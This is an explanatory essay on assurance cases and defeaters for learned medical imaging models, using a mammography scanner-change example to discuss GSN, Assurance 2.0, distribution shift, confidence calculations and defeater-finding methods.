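# Assurance cases with explicit defeaters for learned medical imaging: can documented validity conditions bound where a model may be trusted?

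## Assurance cases and learned imaging pipelines: the basic ideas

An assurance case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system has a stated property in a stated use and setting. Engineers have written such cases for nuclear reactors, railways and drug pumps, and researchers now write them for software that analyses medical images. Much of that software is learned, meaning that its rules for telling a tumour from normal tissue come from training on example images and were not written by a person.

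Suppose a hospital uses a learned model to help read screening mammograms, which are x-ray images of the breast. The model did well when its developer tested it on 10,000 past examinations, all from one make of scanner. The hospital now installs a scanner from another manufacturer. The model and its test results are the same as before, but someone has to decide whether the results apply to images from the new scanner. The hospital could repeat the test, but that takes time and confirmed diagnoses. It could also assume that the two scanners are similar enough, or switch the model off. An assurance case would not make this decision, but it could have recorded in advance which scanners the evidence covers and why anyone expected that evidence to apply to other scanners. The open question is whether such a record can identify the limits within which clinicians may trust a model's outputs.

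### Where assurance cases come from

The Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a British organisation for safety engineers, defines an assurance case in its *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021). The argument has to be "reasoned and compelling", rest on evidence, and conclude that the system will work as intended "for a defined application in a defined environment". Engineers call an assurance case about safety a safety case.

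Sujan, Habli and colleagues (2016) trace how accidents drove the early adoption of safety cases in *Should healthcare providers do safety cases?* A fire at the Windscale nuclear site in 1957 led to the Nuclear Installations Act 1959, revised in 1965, which introduced licences and a duty to produce a safety case. Offshore oil operators came under a similar duty after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in 1988. The railways followed in 1994, after a fire at King's Cross underground station, a derailment at Clapham and a privatisation that split the network among many companies. Kelly (2011) points out in *Introduction to Safety Cases* that these industries already had safety standards, often as prescriptive codes. Under such a code, the operator shows that it meets technical requirements listed by the regulator, whereas under a safety-case regime the regulator sets a goal and the operator has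 to argue that its own plant achieves it.

Medicine was late to adopt assurance cases. Between 2005 and 2009 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) received more than 56,000 reports of adverse events with infusion pumps, which deliver fluids and drugs into a patient at a controlled rate. In *Infusion Pumps Total Product Life Cycle* (2014) the agency recommended that manufacturers submit a safety assurance case built from claims, arguments and evidence. It also addressed a problem close to the hospital's, advising that a manufacturer that tests only representative configurations of a pump should describe how the data are relevant to the configurations it did not test.

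It is much less clear whether assurance cases make anything safer. Sujan and colleagues reviewed six UK industries and found that they had adopted safety cases because writing the reasoning down seemed better than leaving it implicit. The reviewers found no empirical evidence that regulation with safety cases works better than regulation without them. The airborne side of civil aviation has an extremely low accident rate and does not require safety cases. The official review into the loss of a British Nimrod military aircraft in 2006 severely criticised how people had built and assessed the aircraft's safety case. The attraction of assurance cases for imaging models therefore has to be what a written argument lets other people check.

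### A small example in Goal Structuring Notation

Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which originated at the University of York in the early 1990s, is a way of drawing an assurance case as a diagram. In words, a fragment for the mammography model might run as follows:

- Goal 1: At this hospital, the model flags at least 75% of the women who have cancer and clears at least 88% of those who do not.
- Context: Model version 2.1, with its decision threshold at 0.6, on standard screening views.
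- Strategy: Argue separately for each type of scanner in use.
- Goal 2: The model meets both targets on scanner A.
- Solution: The developer's test report on 10,000 examinations from scanner A.
- Assumption: The women who attend in future will resemble the women in the test.

A goal states a claim, which is either true or false. A strategy explains how lower goals together support a higher one. A solution is a reference to a piece of evidence. One kind of arrow links claims to whatever supports them, and another links them to their context and assumptions. No goal may support itself, even indirectly.

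Contexts and assumptions look alike on the page, but a context limits the scope of a claim and the whole argument beneath it, while an assumption is a statement that the writers have deliberately left unsupported. If they write "scanner A only" as a context, the new machine falls outside the claim, and the hospital clearly needs either a third goal, for scanner B, or a reason to do without one. If they instead write the assumption "all digital mammography scanners give equivalent images", the claim covers the new machine, but its truth depends on a statement that nobody has tested. A reviewer who doubts that statement can attach a defeater to it, which is a recorded reason why that part of the argument may fail. A GSN diagram gives the reviewer specific statements to question, but SCSC warns that drawing an argument in GSN does not establish that it is true.

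### The imaging pipeline, stage by stage

A realistic context would be longer than the one in that fragment, because the model sits near the end of the imaging pipeline, a chain of equipment, software and people. Evidence about the model can stop being relevant at any point along that chain.

*Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2020) describes a hypothetical team that trains a prostate-cancer model on images from a high-resolution 3-tesla MRI scanner, mostly of younger men, for use in clinics with ordinary 1.5-tesla scanners. The clinics' images will differ in quality, and their older patients' prostates will differ in size and appearance. The two differences can also combine, since a model trained on such data may have learned to use image quality itself to predict cancer.

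The acquisition protocol is the settings and procedure for a scan, including radiation dose, slice thickness, contrast agent and the patient's position. Two hospitals with the same scanner model can use different protocols. Differences in protocol or hardware measurably change the images, according to Richiardi, Ravano and colleagues (2025), and models typically perform worse as a result.

Reconstruction is easier to overlook. A CT or MRI scanner records raw measurements, and software computes the picture from them, so a software update can change the texture and noise of every image even when the hardware stays the same. Further processing then resamples the image, adjusts its brightness, and perhaps crops or compresses it. Developers often use this step to remove differences between scanners, so changing it can bring those differences back.

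A retrained model may give a different output for any image, so test results apply to a specific version, not to the product as a whole. Most models produce a score, and a decision threshold turns the score into "positive" or "negative". A hospital that lowers the threshold to miss fewer cancers changes the system's behaviour without changing the model.

The chain starts with patients, who differ from place to place. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes a study of ovarian tumours at 17 centres in seven countries. At specialist cancer centres, 26% of the patients had a malignant tumour, compared with 10% at the other centres.

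The pipeline ends with a reader, usually a radiologist, who may follow the output, overrule it or stop paying attention to it. Sujan, Thimbleby and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring safe artificial intelligence in critical ambulance service response*, report a Danish trial that shows how much the user's response can matter. An AI system recognised cardiac arrest in emergency calls better than human operators did, but operators who had its support did not improve significantly. Habli, Lawton and Porter (2020) argue in *Artificial intelligence in health care* that where a clinician makes the final decision, nobody can assure the software in isolation, because the system includes the clinician.

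### Why the evidence is a sample

With programmed software, an engineer can usually state the right output for every permitted input. For example, a program that reports the volume of a region outlined by a radiologist should count the voxels (three-dimensional pixels) inside the outline and multiply by the volume of one voxel. A tester can work out the answer by hand, and any discrepancy is a fault. The tester cannot try every outline, but can use the rule and the code to reason about the untested ones.

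Nobody can write the corresponding rule for "this mammogram shows cancer", which is the main reason to train a model. Habli and colleagues make the same point about a learned system that recommends treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They argue that no specification can fully capture the system's intended function, because the function is too diverse and its developers and clinicians understand it too incompletely.

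A developer instead has a sample of images with known answers and a count of how often the model agreed with them. That count directly supports claims only about images that arise in the same way as the sample, and testers have no rule for extending those claims to other images. The "known" answers can also be unreliable. In one exercise that Van Calster and colleagues describe, seven expert radiologists labelled 100 chest x-rays for pneumonia, and all seven agreed on only 52.

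### Measures of performance

Suppose 100 of the 10,000 women in the developer's test had cancer. The model flagged 80 of them, and also flagged 990 of the 9,900 women without cancer. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease that the model flags, which is 80 out of 100, or 80%. Specificity is the share of people without the disease that the model clears, which is 8,910 out of 9,900, or 90%. In breast screening, the recall rate is the share of all women called back for further tests. If the clinic calls back everyone the model flags, the recall rate is 1,070 out of 10,000, or 10.7%. The term can be confusing because "recall" on its own means sensitivity in machine learning, as *Metrics reloaded* (2022), a guide to measures for image analysis, notes.

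Unlike these figures, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC) does not depend on the threshold. The curve plots sensitivity against the rate of false alarms as the threshold moves from strict to lenient. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen woman with cancer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen woman without it. A value of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect. An AUC of 0.92 in this test would mean that the woman with cancer scores higher in about 911,000 of the 990,000 possible pairs.

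For models that outline a structure, the usual measure is the Dice coefficient, which *A comparative study of 2D image segmentation algorithms for traumatic brain lesions* (2020) gives as 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN). TP is the number of pixels that both the model and the expert marked, FP the number that only the model marked, and FN the number that only the expert marked. Dice ranges from 0 for no overlap to 1 for complete overlap. If an expert marks 100 pixels as tumour and the model marks 80, with 72 in common, Dice is 144/180, or 0.8.

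In the second row below, the new scanner produces sharper images and every score rises by the same amount, but the threshold stays the same. In the third row, the clinic still uses the old scanner but has begun to take women with symptoms, and ten times as many women have cancer. The figures are invented, and the third row assumes that the model detects these cancers exactly as well as before.

| Setting (10,000 women) | Sensitivity | Specificity | Recall rate | Share of flagged women with cancer |
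|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original test, 100 cancers | 80% | 90% | 10.7% | 7.5% |
| New scanner, 100 cancers | 90% | 80% | 20.7% | 4.3% |
| Old scanner, 1,000 cancers | 80% | 90% | 17.0% | 47.1% |

With the new scanner, the model clears only 80% of the women without cancer, so the recall rate nearly doubles and Goal 1 is false. Adding the same amount to every score leaves the women in the same order, so the AUC is still 0.92 and a hospital that monitored only the AUC would not detect the problem.

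### Distribution shift and three kinds of validity condition

Both changes in the table are examples of distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was tested on and the data it receives in use. Castro and colleagues distinguish five kinds. The change may be in the scanner or protocol (acquisition shift), the make-up of the population, the prevalence of the disease, the way the disease appears in the body, or the criteria people use to label the images. Van Calster and colleagues warn that "better" measurements than those used in development can lower a model's performance, so the new scanner could do harm even if it is the superior machine.

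The natural defence is to write down what has to stay the same. A validity condition is a stated property of the input or setting that must hold for the evidence about a model to apply. All the conditions for one version of a model make up its documented regime. How useful a condition is depends largely on whether anyone can tell when it fails.

Some conditions concern metadata, the descriptive fields stored in an image file, such as the scanner's manufacturer and model or the patient's age. Software can check these fields for every image, but it is harder to know which ones matter. Van Calster and colleagues describe a model that detected hip fractures on x-rays with an AUC of 0.78. When researchers compared fracture and non-fracture cases matched on age, sex, body mass index and similar patient details, the AUC fell to 0.67. When they also matched the scanner and details of the hospital's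 process, such as the priority of the order, it fell to 0.52. Much of the model's apparent skill had come from the circumstances in which hospitals took the images, which a list of conditions mentioning only hips and adult patients would have left out.

Other conditions concern measurable image properties, such as noise, sharpness, contrast, or features that a neural network extracts. In *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024) altered the mix of scanners in sets of 250 mammography examinations and tried to detect the change. Comparing the outputs of a model that graded breast density detected 25% of the shifts, while comparing image features detected at least 80%, unless the network that extracted them had random weights. These tests compare groups of examinations, so a hospital needs a batch from the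 new scanner before it can run them, and a positive result does not identify which individual images are unsafe to pass to the model.

The remaining conditions, such as the share of patients in the queue who have the disease and the reasons their doctors sent them, cannot be read from the file's fields or measured on one image, but they still determine what the evidence is worth. Castro and colleagues observe that a set of skin images with biopsy results does not represent moles in general, because doctors biopsy a mole only if it looks suspicious. *External validation of clinical prediction models using big datasets from e-health records* gives an example from outside imaging. The Wells score for blood clots in deep veins, developed with hospital outpatients, does not adequately rule out clots in patients who see a general practitioner.

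The model's scores across many examinations give some information about disease prevalence, and Roschewitz and colleagues estimate prevalence from them as one step of their method. But a change in the images can shift the scores in much the same way as a change in prevalence. Such an estimate is reliable only if the images have not changed, and here they may have, because the hospital has just replaced its scanner.

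## How defeaters challenge an assurance argument

In the mammography example, the defeater about scanner equivalence affects what the hospital may conclude from the developer's test. Its effect depends on the kind of doubt it expresses and on how the hospital responds to that doubt.

### Rebutting and undercutting defeaters

The philosopher John Pollock studied how people reason from evidence that is good but not conclusive. Someone who sees a wall that looks red has a reason to believe it is red. If the person who painted the wall then says it is white, the viewer has a reason to believe it is not red, which Pollock called a rebutting defeater. If the viewer instead learns that a red lamp is shining on the wall, they have what Pollock called an undercutting defeater. The wall's appearance is no longer a good reason to think it is red, but the viewer has no new reason to think it is another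 colour, because a red wall would look the same under the lamp.

Safety engineers borrowed both terms. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), for example, uses them to separate reasons to believe a conclusion is false from reasons to merely doubt it.

Suppose the hospital cites the developer's test report to claim that, on scanner B, the model clears at least 88% of women who do not have cancer. An audit in which the model cleared only 800 of 1,000 such women on scanner B would rebut the claim. The developer's test included no images from scanner B, which undercuts the inference from the report to the claim. The report may be accurate, and the model may do well on scanner B, but the report is not a reason to think so.

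*Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) uses a finer division, in which a reason to distrust the evidence itself is an "undermining" defeater. The seven radiologists all agreed on only 52 of 100 chest x-rays, and their disagreement would be an undermining defeater against any test that took one radiologist's labels as the truth.

Distribution shift usually raises an undercutting doubt first. When a new scanner arrives, no result yet contradicts the claim, so a hospital that waits for a rebuttal will keep using the model until it has called back enough healthy women for someone to notice.

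### How Assurance 2.0 builds a case

Assurance 2.0 is a method for writing assurance cases that gives defeaters a formal role. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby proposed it in a manifesto, *Assurance 2.0* (2020), which calls for a "systematic search for defeaters". Its claims are much like goals in GSN, but it is stricter about the reasoning between them. A GSN strategy can describe any kind of reasoning, whereas Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance 2.0 in a Nutshell*, allow only five kinds of step:

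- Concretion makes a vague claim precise. "The model is accurate enough" becomes "version 2.1, at a threshold of 0.6, has a sensitivity of at least 75% and a specificity of at least 88%".
- Decomposition splits a claim into parts, such as one for each scanner.
- Substitution replaces a claim with a different one that is meant to imply it, such as a claim about a test in place of a claim about future patients.
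- Calculation works out one value from others, such as the recall rate from sensitivity, specificity and prevalence.
- Evidence incorporation ties a piece of evidence to a claim about what somebody measured.

A step usually also has a side-claim, which states the condition under which the reasoning works. Splitting the argument into scanner A and scanner B works only if the hospital uses no other scanners. Applying the developer's test results to the hospital's own patients works only if the two sets of women and images are alike in the ways that matter. Most validity conditions for an imaging model are naturally side-claims.

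Evidence enters the argument in two stages. The measured claim is that the model flagged 80 of the 100 women with cancer in the developer's test. The useful claim is that it will flag at least 75% of the women with cancer at this hospital. To judge whether the measurement supports the useful claim, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest comparing how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true with how likely it would be if the claim were false. One such measure, due to the statistician I. J. Good, is

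log [ P(E | C) / P(E | not C) ]

where E is the evidence and C the useful claim. Suppose reviewers think that good results on scanner A would be 95% likely if the model also worked on scanner B, and 85% likely if it did not. The ratio is 1.12 and its logarithm (to base 10) is about 0.05, so the test says almost nothing about scanner B. For a test on scanner B itself, the two figures might be 95% and 5%, which give a ratio of 19 and a logarithm of about 1.3. The probabilities are invented, and reviewers can apply the idea without any numbers. The useful habit is to consider whether the same good result would have turned up anyway.

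The remaining component is a theory, here meaning a reusable argument for a whole method that states its conditions. Bloomfield and Rushby would like standards bodies to publish theories instead of guidelines. Argument patterns for machine learning are an attempt at something similar.

### What happens when someone raises a defeater

*Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) gives rules for working out which claims a doubt affects. Each claim is true, false or unsupported. A claim that rests on others is true only if all its subclaims and its side-claim are true, and otherwise it is unsupported. A defeater makes the claim it points to unsupported unless somebody shows that the defeater is false, even if the defeater is only "I think there's something missing here", with no argument behind it. The claims that rest on that claim then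 become unsupported too, up to the top claim.

Under these rules, a doubtful or false side-claim leaves the top claim in doubt but does not show it to be false. If the hospital turns out to have a third scanner, the side-claim "we use only A and B" is false and the hospital loses its argument for the top claim, but it does not follow that the model performs badly. Concluding that the top claim is false would be denying the antecedent, the fallacy of inferring "if not P then not Q" from "if P then Q".

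The hospital can respond to a defeater by refuting it, or showing that the doubt is mistaken. Suppose the defeater is that the model's scores run higher on scanner B than on scanner A. The hospital images 200 volunteers on both machines and finds no difference large enough to matter. It can then attach a second defeater to the first, stating that the scores do not run higher, with the comparison as evidence. If reviewers find this convincing, the original defeater is refuted and the main argument stands unchanged. Bloomfield and colleagues recommend keeping the refuted defeater in the case as a comment, because a later reviewer may well have the same doubt.

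The second defeater must refute the first, not just cast doubt on it, because under the rules an unsettled defeater blocks the claim just as a confirmed one does. Any further defeater must also add something new, as the comparison of 200 volunteers does. If it merely contradicts the one above it, it only restates the claim, since it amounts to "it is not the case that the claim is not true". In 2024 the software that supports Assurance 2.0 did not yet perform this kind of reasoning about false claims, so the rules were partly a design for a tool.

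If the comparison instead confirms that scores are higher, the hospital has to repair the case, and perhaps the system too. It could set and test a separate threshold for scanner B, or restrict the claim to scanner A. It could also add a monitor that detects the dangerous condition during use, which Bloomfield and colleagues mention as a possible response to a system flaw. For an imaging model, this monitor could be an input check that blocks images from scanner B before they reach the model.

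Finally, the hospital can accept the defeater as a residual doubt. For example, the comparison may have included only two women with breast implants, too few to support a conclusion. The hospital must then justify its acceptance in writing, considering both how likely the problem is and how bad it could be. In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) class a doubt as significant if it exceeds the threshold for concern on its own, and a significant doubt may not be accepted as residual. Minor doubts are each below the threshold but may exceed it together, so someone has to count them, since ten might be tolerable when a hundred are not. Negligible doubts stay below the threshold even when there are many of them.

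*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) concludes that a safety case is incomplete until its writers have dismissed or accepted every potential defeater. Taken literally, this rule would make the case for a system already in use incomplete each time somebody thought of a new problem. The paper therefore also calls for a quick way to investigate defeaters that appear after deployment, starting with the most significant.

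### What "indefeasible" confidence demands

A case in Assurance 2.0 has to pass three tests of increasing difficulty. It is valid if its claims fit together, which software can check. It is sound if people also judge that each step and each piece of evidence supports the claims based on it. It is indefeasibly sound if no credible new information would change that judgement.

In his slides *Indefeasible Assurance*, Rushby motivates the last test with an old problem in epistemology. A person can have a justified belief that is true only by luck, because the justification was poor and a mistake happened to do no harm. A hospital could be in this position with its new scanner if it had never compared the machines and they happened to produce equivalent images. Its belief in the model would be true and its test report genuine, but it would have had no protection if the images had differed.

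Philosophers who use indefeasibility to define knowledge usually mean that no information exists that would overturn the belief. Rushby accepts that only an omniscient being could establish this, and asks instead that the people making the case cannot imagine any such information. This standard is achievable, but it depends on who is doing the imagining. A team with no medical physicist will find it easier to reach indefeasible confidence about scanners than a team with one, even though it has less reason to be confident. Bloomfield and colleagues want developers to generate doubts deliberately and evaluators to add their own, but this helps only if some of those people know things that the case's writers do not.

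### Supporting a claim by removing doubts

Defeaters have a larger role in eliminative argumentation. An ordinary assurance case uses them to test the argument that a system is safe. An eliminative case starts from the claim that the system is unsafe, lists the ways this could be true, and refutes each one. Bloomfield and colleagues trace the idea to Francis Bacon, who in 1620 proposed establishing a theory by ruling out the reasons it might be false. Charles Weinstock, John Goodenough and Ari Klein turned it into a method for assurance.

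In Assurance 2.0, this kind of argument begins with an exact defeater, which states the exact negation of the claim it points to. For the new scanner, it would be "the model does not meet its targets on scanner B". The hospital might list four ways this could happen: the images differ, the patients sent to scanner B differ, the threshold is wrong for scanner B, or the software that passes images to the model mishandles them. If the hospital refutes all four and there is no fifth way, the model meets its targets.

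The conclusion depends heavily on the second "if". An ordinary case has a similar weakness, because its decompositions also need side-claims about completeness, but it has some direct support for its conclusion, such as a test on scanner B, while a purely eliminative case relies on the list. This suggests that the two styles work best together for a learned model, because it has no written rule from which anyone could derive a complete list of its possible failures.

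### When a condition stops holding

An assumption, a context note and a defeater can all record the same fact about scanners, but each affects the argument differently when that fact changes. The table compares four ways of recording the limit on the developer's evidence.

| How the hospital records the limit | While it uses only scanner A | When scanner B arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Context: "scanner A only" | The claim covers every image in use | The claim is as well supported as before but does not cover the new images |
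| Assumption: "all digital scanners give equivalent images" | Reviewers treat it as true without evidence | Reviewers go on treating it as true until somebody challenges it |
| Side-claim: "every scanner in use was in the test" | The equipment inventory supports it | The new inventory contradicts it, and the claim above it becomes unsupported |
| Defeater: "a scanner outside the test is in use" | The inventory refutes it, and it remains as a comment | The refutation fails, and the claim becomes unsupported once somebody reopens the defeater |

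The context note is accurate throughout, but it is easy to overlook because nothing in the argument becomes false or unsupported. As Graydon and Holloway, two critics of confidence calculations, write, in GSN "context is not a proposition". The assumption is riskier because the diagram looks equally complete whether or not the assumption still holds. By contrast, a side-claim or a defeater has a status that can change and a rule for what follows when it does.

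Bloomfield and colleagues note that GSN also has an extension that lets a reviewer direct a challenge at any element or link, with a large X marking a goal that the challenge has refuted. Experts must then judge how much of the rest of the argument is affected, whereas Assurance 2.0 has a rule for this. With either notation, a person or an input check has to detect a new scanner.

*Propagating knowledge strength through assurance arguments using three-valued logic* (Hafver, McGeorge and colleagues, 2025) proposes a sensible criterion for when a claim may be left as an assumption. Somebody must be able to reliably enforce the claim, or detect that it has failed and take countermeasures, or reasonably require someone else to control it. "Every image comes from scanner A" meets the criterion because software can read the scanner's name from the file and reject images from other scanners. "The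 women who attend in future will resemble the women in the test" meets it only if the hospital can detect when they do not.

### Putting a number on confidence

Two cases with no open defeaters can still deserve different amounts of confidence. Bloomfield and Rushby's 2025 method expresses confidence in each claim as the probability that reviewers assign to its being true. It applies only after a case has passed the logical tests, and it works upwards from the evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby's older methods either multiplied the confidence in the subclaims or added up the doubts, and both gave very low figures for any large argument. The new method uses different formulas for different relations between the subclaims.

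If the subclaims cover separate parts of the problem, the reviewers take a weighted average and multiply it by their confidence in the side-claim. Suppose they place 40% of the risk with scanner A and 60% with scanner B, which they know less well. They are 95% confident in the claim about A and 85% confident in the claim about B. The hospital also sends some women to a mobile unit, and the reviewers are 90% confident that the unit has one of the same two scanners. The calculation is

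(0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.85) × 0.9 = 0.89 × 0.9 = 0.80

The reviewers' confidence in the top claim is therefore 80%. This figure describes their belief in a claim about the model's performance, not the share of women for whom the model is right. It is also different from a statistical bound on the model's error.

If the subclaims are different lines of evidence for the same claim, the reviewers multiply the doubts. The comparison of volunteers might leave them 10% doubtful about scanner B. Tests with a phantom, an object with known contents that stands in for a breast, might leave them 20% doubtful. If the two methods fail independently, the remaining doubt is 0.1 × 0.2, or 2%, and confidence is 98%. But if the phantom tests find only problems that the volunteer comparison would have found, confidence stays at 90%.

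The total confidence in an argument depends heavily on a judgement about how the pieces of evidence are related. In Bloomfield and Rushby's worked comparison, three subclaims with confidence of 90%, 85% and 80% give a total between 55%, under the most conservative formula, and 99.7%, if the doubts are independent. They recommend trying several formulas when nobody knows which relation holds.

Graydon and Holloway examined 12 earlier methods and built examples in which the arithmetic gave absurd results. In one, the conclusion that a system is safe rests partly on having a complete list of hazards. Cutting confidence in that list from 99.9% to 0.01% lowered confidence in safety only from about 90% to about 86%. Bloomfield and Rushby answer that their method multiplies by confidence in the side-claim, so the result would fall to almost zero. This seems a good reply.

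Bloomfield and Rushby's reply to a second example is less satisfying. When an argument has 19 subclaims at 95% and one at 50%, the new method's simple average is still 93%, which hides the weak subclaim. They concede that the formulas are not very sensitive here, but say that reviewers would never have judged the weak subclaim true, so the calculation would not have started. That may be right, but then the reviewers' judgement prevents the error and the number contributes nothing. A hidden weak subclaim is a particular worry for imaging, where it could concern a small group of patients for whom the model fails badly.

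Hafver and colleagues object to the numbers more generally, because a probability does not show how anyone arrived at it. They would instead have reviewers rate each claim as true, false or uncertain. Reviewers may call a claim true or false only if the evidence points consistently in one direction, its interpretation is uncontroversial, its source is trustworthy and its methods are sound. The paper's example is a learned tool that finds cracks in photographs of structures. The tool matched human experts who looked at the same photographs, but one defeater is that experts might find more cracks by inspecting the real surface. Nobody has settled whether they would, so the top claim is uncertain, however good the test results are. Hafver and colleagues have not yet tried the method on a real case, and its weakness is that it treats trivial and serious uncertainties alike.

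Such numbers are probably most useful to the team that writes the case. In the example, raising confidence about scanner B by ten percentage points would add more to the total than doing the same for scanner A, so the hospital should spend its next month of testing on B. A clinician deciding whether to trust a particular output learns little from "80%" and would be helped more by knowing that the open doubt is about the mobile unit.

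### Can anyone list every defeater?

The main objection to this approach is that a defeater can challenge an argument only if somebody has thought of it. *Supporting Assurance Case Development Using Generative AI* states that eliminative argumentation does not guarantee that engineers will identify all the relevant defeaters. The hip-fracture model shows how serious an omission can be, because much of its apparent skill came from details such as the priority of the x-ray order. A reviewer could have attached many reasonable defeaters about age, bone density and image quality, answered them all, and still approved a model that had learned very little about fractures.

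The objection covers both problems that another specialist knows about but the team has overlooked and problems that nobody knows about yet. Better search methods can help with the overlooked problems, and researchers have recently proposed several.

One checklist of defeaters comes from *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases*. Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2025) searched 20 years of literature for published safety arguments that recorded their defeaters. They found few, and ended up with six arguments from ten papers, including some of their own work on small drones. They derived seven categories from these arguments, which are listed below with invented mammography examples.

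| Category | Example for the mammography model |
|---|---|
| Logical fallacy | "It has caused no known harm so far, so it is safe" |
| Contextual | A technician loads the wrong threshold after an update |
| Evidence validity | The images have changed gradually since the test |
| Requirements | The sensitivity target ignores how dangerous each cancer is |
| Structural | Every examination passes through one server with no backup |
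| Adversarial | Somebody tampers with the image files |
| Uncertainty | A cause of error that nobody has anticipated |

Gohar and colleagues acknowledge that the sample is small and that the categories overlap, and they have not tested whether the list helps reviewers find more defeaters. They also see a risk that people will stop looking once they have filled every category. A reviewer using the list on the hip-fracture model would have reached the heading about machine learning and evidence, and might have wondered what the training images had in common besides fractures. But no heading would have directed the reviewer to the priority of the order. The last category covers "unknown unknowns" but does not help reviewers find them.

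Another proposal deals with defeaters that people find and then lose track of. In *Defeater Cards*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) reviewed 46 papers and derived 16 criteria for documenting a defeater. Their card records what the defeater challenges, why it matters, who raised it and with what expertise, when it arises, where in the system it applies, and how it will be monitored or mitigated. They filled in cards for two case studies, a drone's collision-avoidance system and a molecular program built from DNA. The drone's assurance argument had relied on several sensors to back one another up. Writing the card showed that badly calibrated sensors could make the same mistakes together, and that combining them would then make matters worse.

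For an imaging model, the most valuable entry on a defeater's card would be the trigger for reviewing the defeater. A card about scanner equivalence could list a new machine or a change of reconstruction software or protocol as triggers, which would give the equipment department a reason to tell the people responsible for the model. Gohar and colleagues leave user studies to future work, so it is unknown whether anyone would keep such cards up to date. A regulator who counted defeaters would also encourage the "defeater hacking" they warn of, in which a team records many trivial defeaters and omits the serious ones to make a case look robust.

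The third proposal is to have language models suggest defeaters. Early studies such as *CoDefeater* (2024) and the GPT-4 Turbo study showed that these models could produce plausible ones. Viger, Murphy and colleagues then used them to generate 171 defeaters for two industrial assurance cases, one about a car's adaptive cruise control and one about the system that protects the Large Hadron Collider. The developers of those cases confirmed 25% of the defeaters as reasonable doubts or real errors in the argument.

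*AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation* (Viger, 2025) reports that eight practitioners who used the tool themselves added about 32% of its suggestions to their cases. Only about 5% of the suggestions could not be fixed. The practitioners and the model each found defeaters that the other missed, so combining their lists would give a longer one, but neither list was complete. Viger points out that the model's mistakes are relatively safe here, because an invented defeater creates unnecessary doubt rather than false confidence. That is true of each suggestion, but a team could still become overconfident if it assumed that no defeaters remained because the model suggested no more.

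Graydon and Lehman (2025), in *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*, are much more sceptical. They surveyed 14 works on language models and assurance arguments. Eight included some test of whether the method worked, but in their view none demonstrated that it did. Several tests checked whether a model could reproduce published defeaters, which the model may have seen during training. The studies also did not compare models with engineers using a printed checklist of common defeater patterns. Graydon and Lehman suggest that if a model has learned those patterns, the engineers might do as well.

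Even scoring the suggestions is hard. Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2026), in *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*, went back to the 171 defeaters and measured how far two expert reviewers had agreed on their quality. They used Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

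For 42 of the 75 cruise-control defeaters (56%), the two reviewers agreed on whether the defeater gave a good reason for doubt. They would have agreed on about 57% by chance, because both gave most of the defeaters top marks, so kappa was slightly below zero. The highest kappa for any part of the assessment was 0.442. Rohlinger and colleagues trained a classifier to score defeaters automatically, with an average F1 score (a measure of accuracy that balances missed cases against false alarms) of 0.84. Because the classifier learned from the defeaters on which the reviewers had agreed, it can imitate their shared opinion but cannot show that the opinion was right. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) extends automatic review to whole GSN cases, using language models as the reviewers.

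Rohlinger and colleagues reused the older defeaters, so their 2026 results describe what a 2024 model could suggest. Current models may well do much better, and a hospital would lose little by asking one. The hospital would still need someone who could tell good suggestions from bad ones, and on this evidence experts often disagree about which are good.

None of these methods addresses defeaters that nobody knows about. The best option for those is to claim less. A claim about "mammography" is open to doubts about every scanner and every population, while a claim about version 2.1 on scanner A, for women attending routine screening, is open to far fewer. This is the strongest argument for writing down validity conditions, since each condition removes a class of possible defeaters without anyone having to list them. But it works only for conditions that somebody thought to record. The developer's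 10,000 examinations also had features that nobody wrote down, such as how the technicians positioned the women and which clinics sent them. If the model depends on one of those features, it can fail on a new image that satisfies every documented condition.

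## Assurance cases for conventional medical image analysis software

A careful reader can work out many of the conditions that a conventional program's input must meet from the program's written rules. Researchers at McMaster University have published assurance cases for two such programs, with no learned components. Their work is a useful test of the idea of documented conditions because it separates mistakes in the software from correct software running on unsuitable data, two problems that are hard to tell apart in a learned model.

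### A correlation for every voxel

In *Building Confidence in Scientific Computing Software Via Assurance Cases*, Smith, Sayari Nejad and Wassyng (2019) chose 3dfim+ as their example, a program of about 1,700 lines in the brain-imaging package AFNI. The program analyses functional MRI (fMRI), in which a scanner records a series of brain images while a person performs a task. Active parts of the brain receive more oxygenated blood, which slightly changes the MRI signal.

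Sayari Nejad (2017), in *A Case Study in Assurance Case Development for Scientific Software*, describes the experiment that supplied the test data. A volunteer tapped the fingers of his right hand for 30 seconds and changed hands when the lights switched. The user of 3dfim+ provides a reference signal, in this experiment a square wave equal to 1 during right-hand tapping and 0 during left-hand tapping. For each voxel, the program then calculates the Pearson correlation between the reference signal A and the measured signal B:

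ρ(A, B) = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(bᵢ − b̄) / √[Σ(aᵢ − ā)² × Σ(bᵢ − b̄)²]

Here aᵢ and bᵢ are the two signals at time i, and ā and b̄ are their averages. The correlation is 1 if the signals rise and fall in perfect proportion, 0 if they have no linear relationship, and −1 if one falls in proportion as the other rises. For a reference of 0, 0, 1, 1 and invented readings of 10, 12, 14, 16, the correlation is 4/√20, or 0.89.

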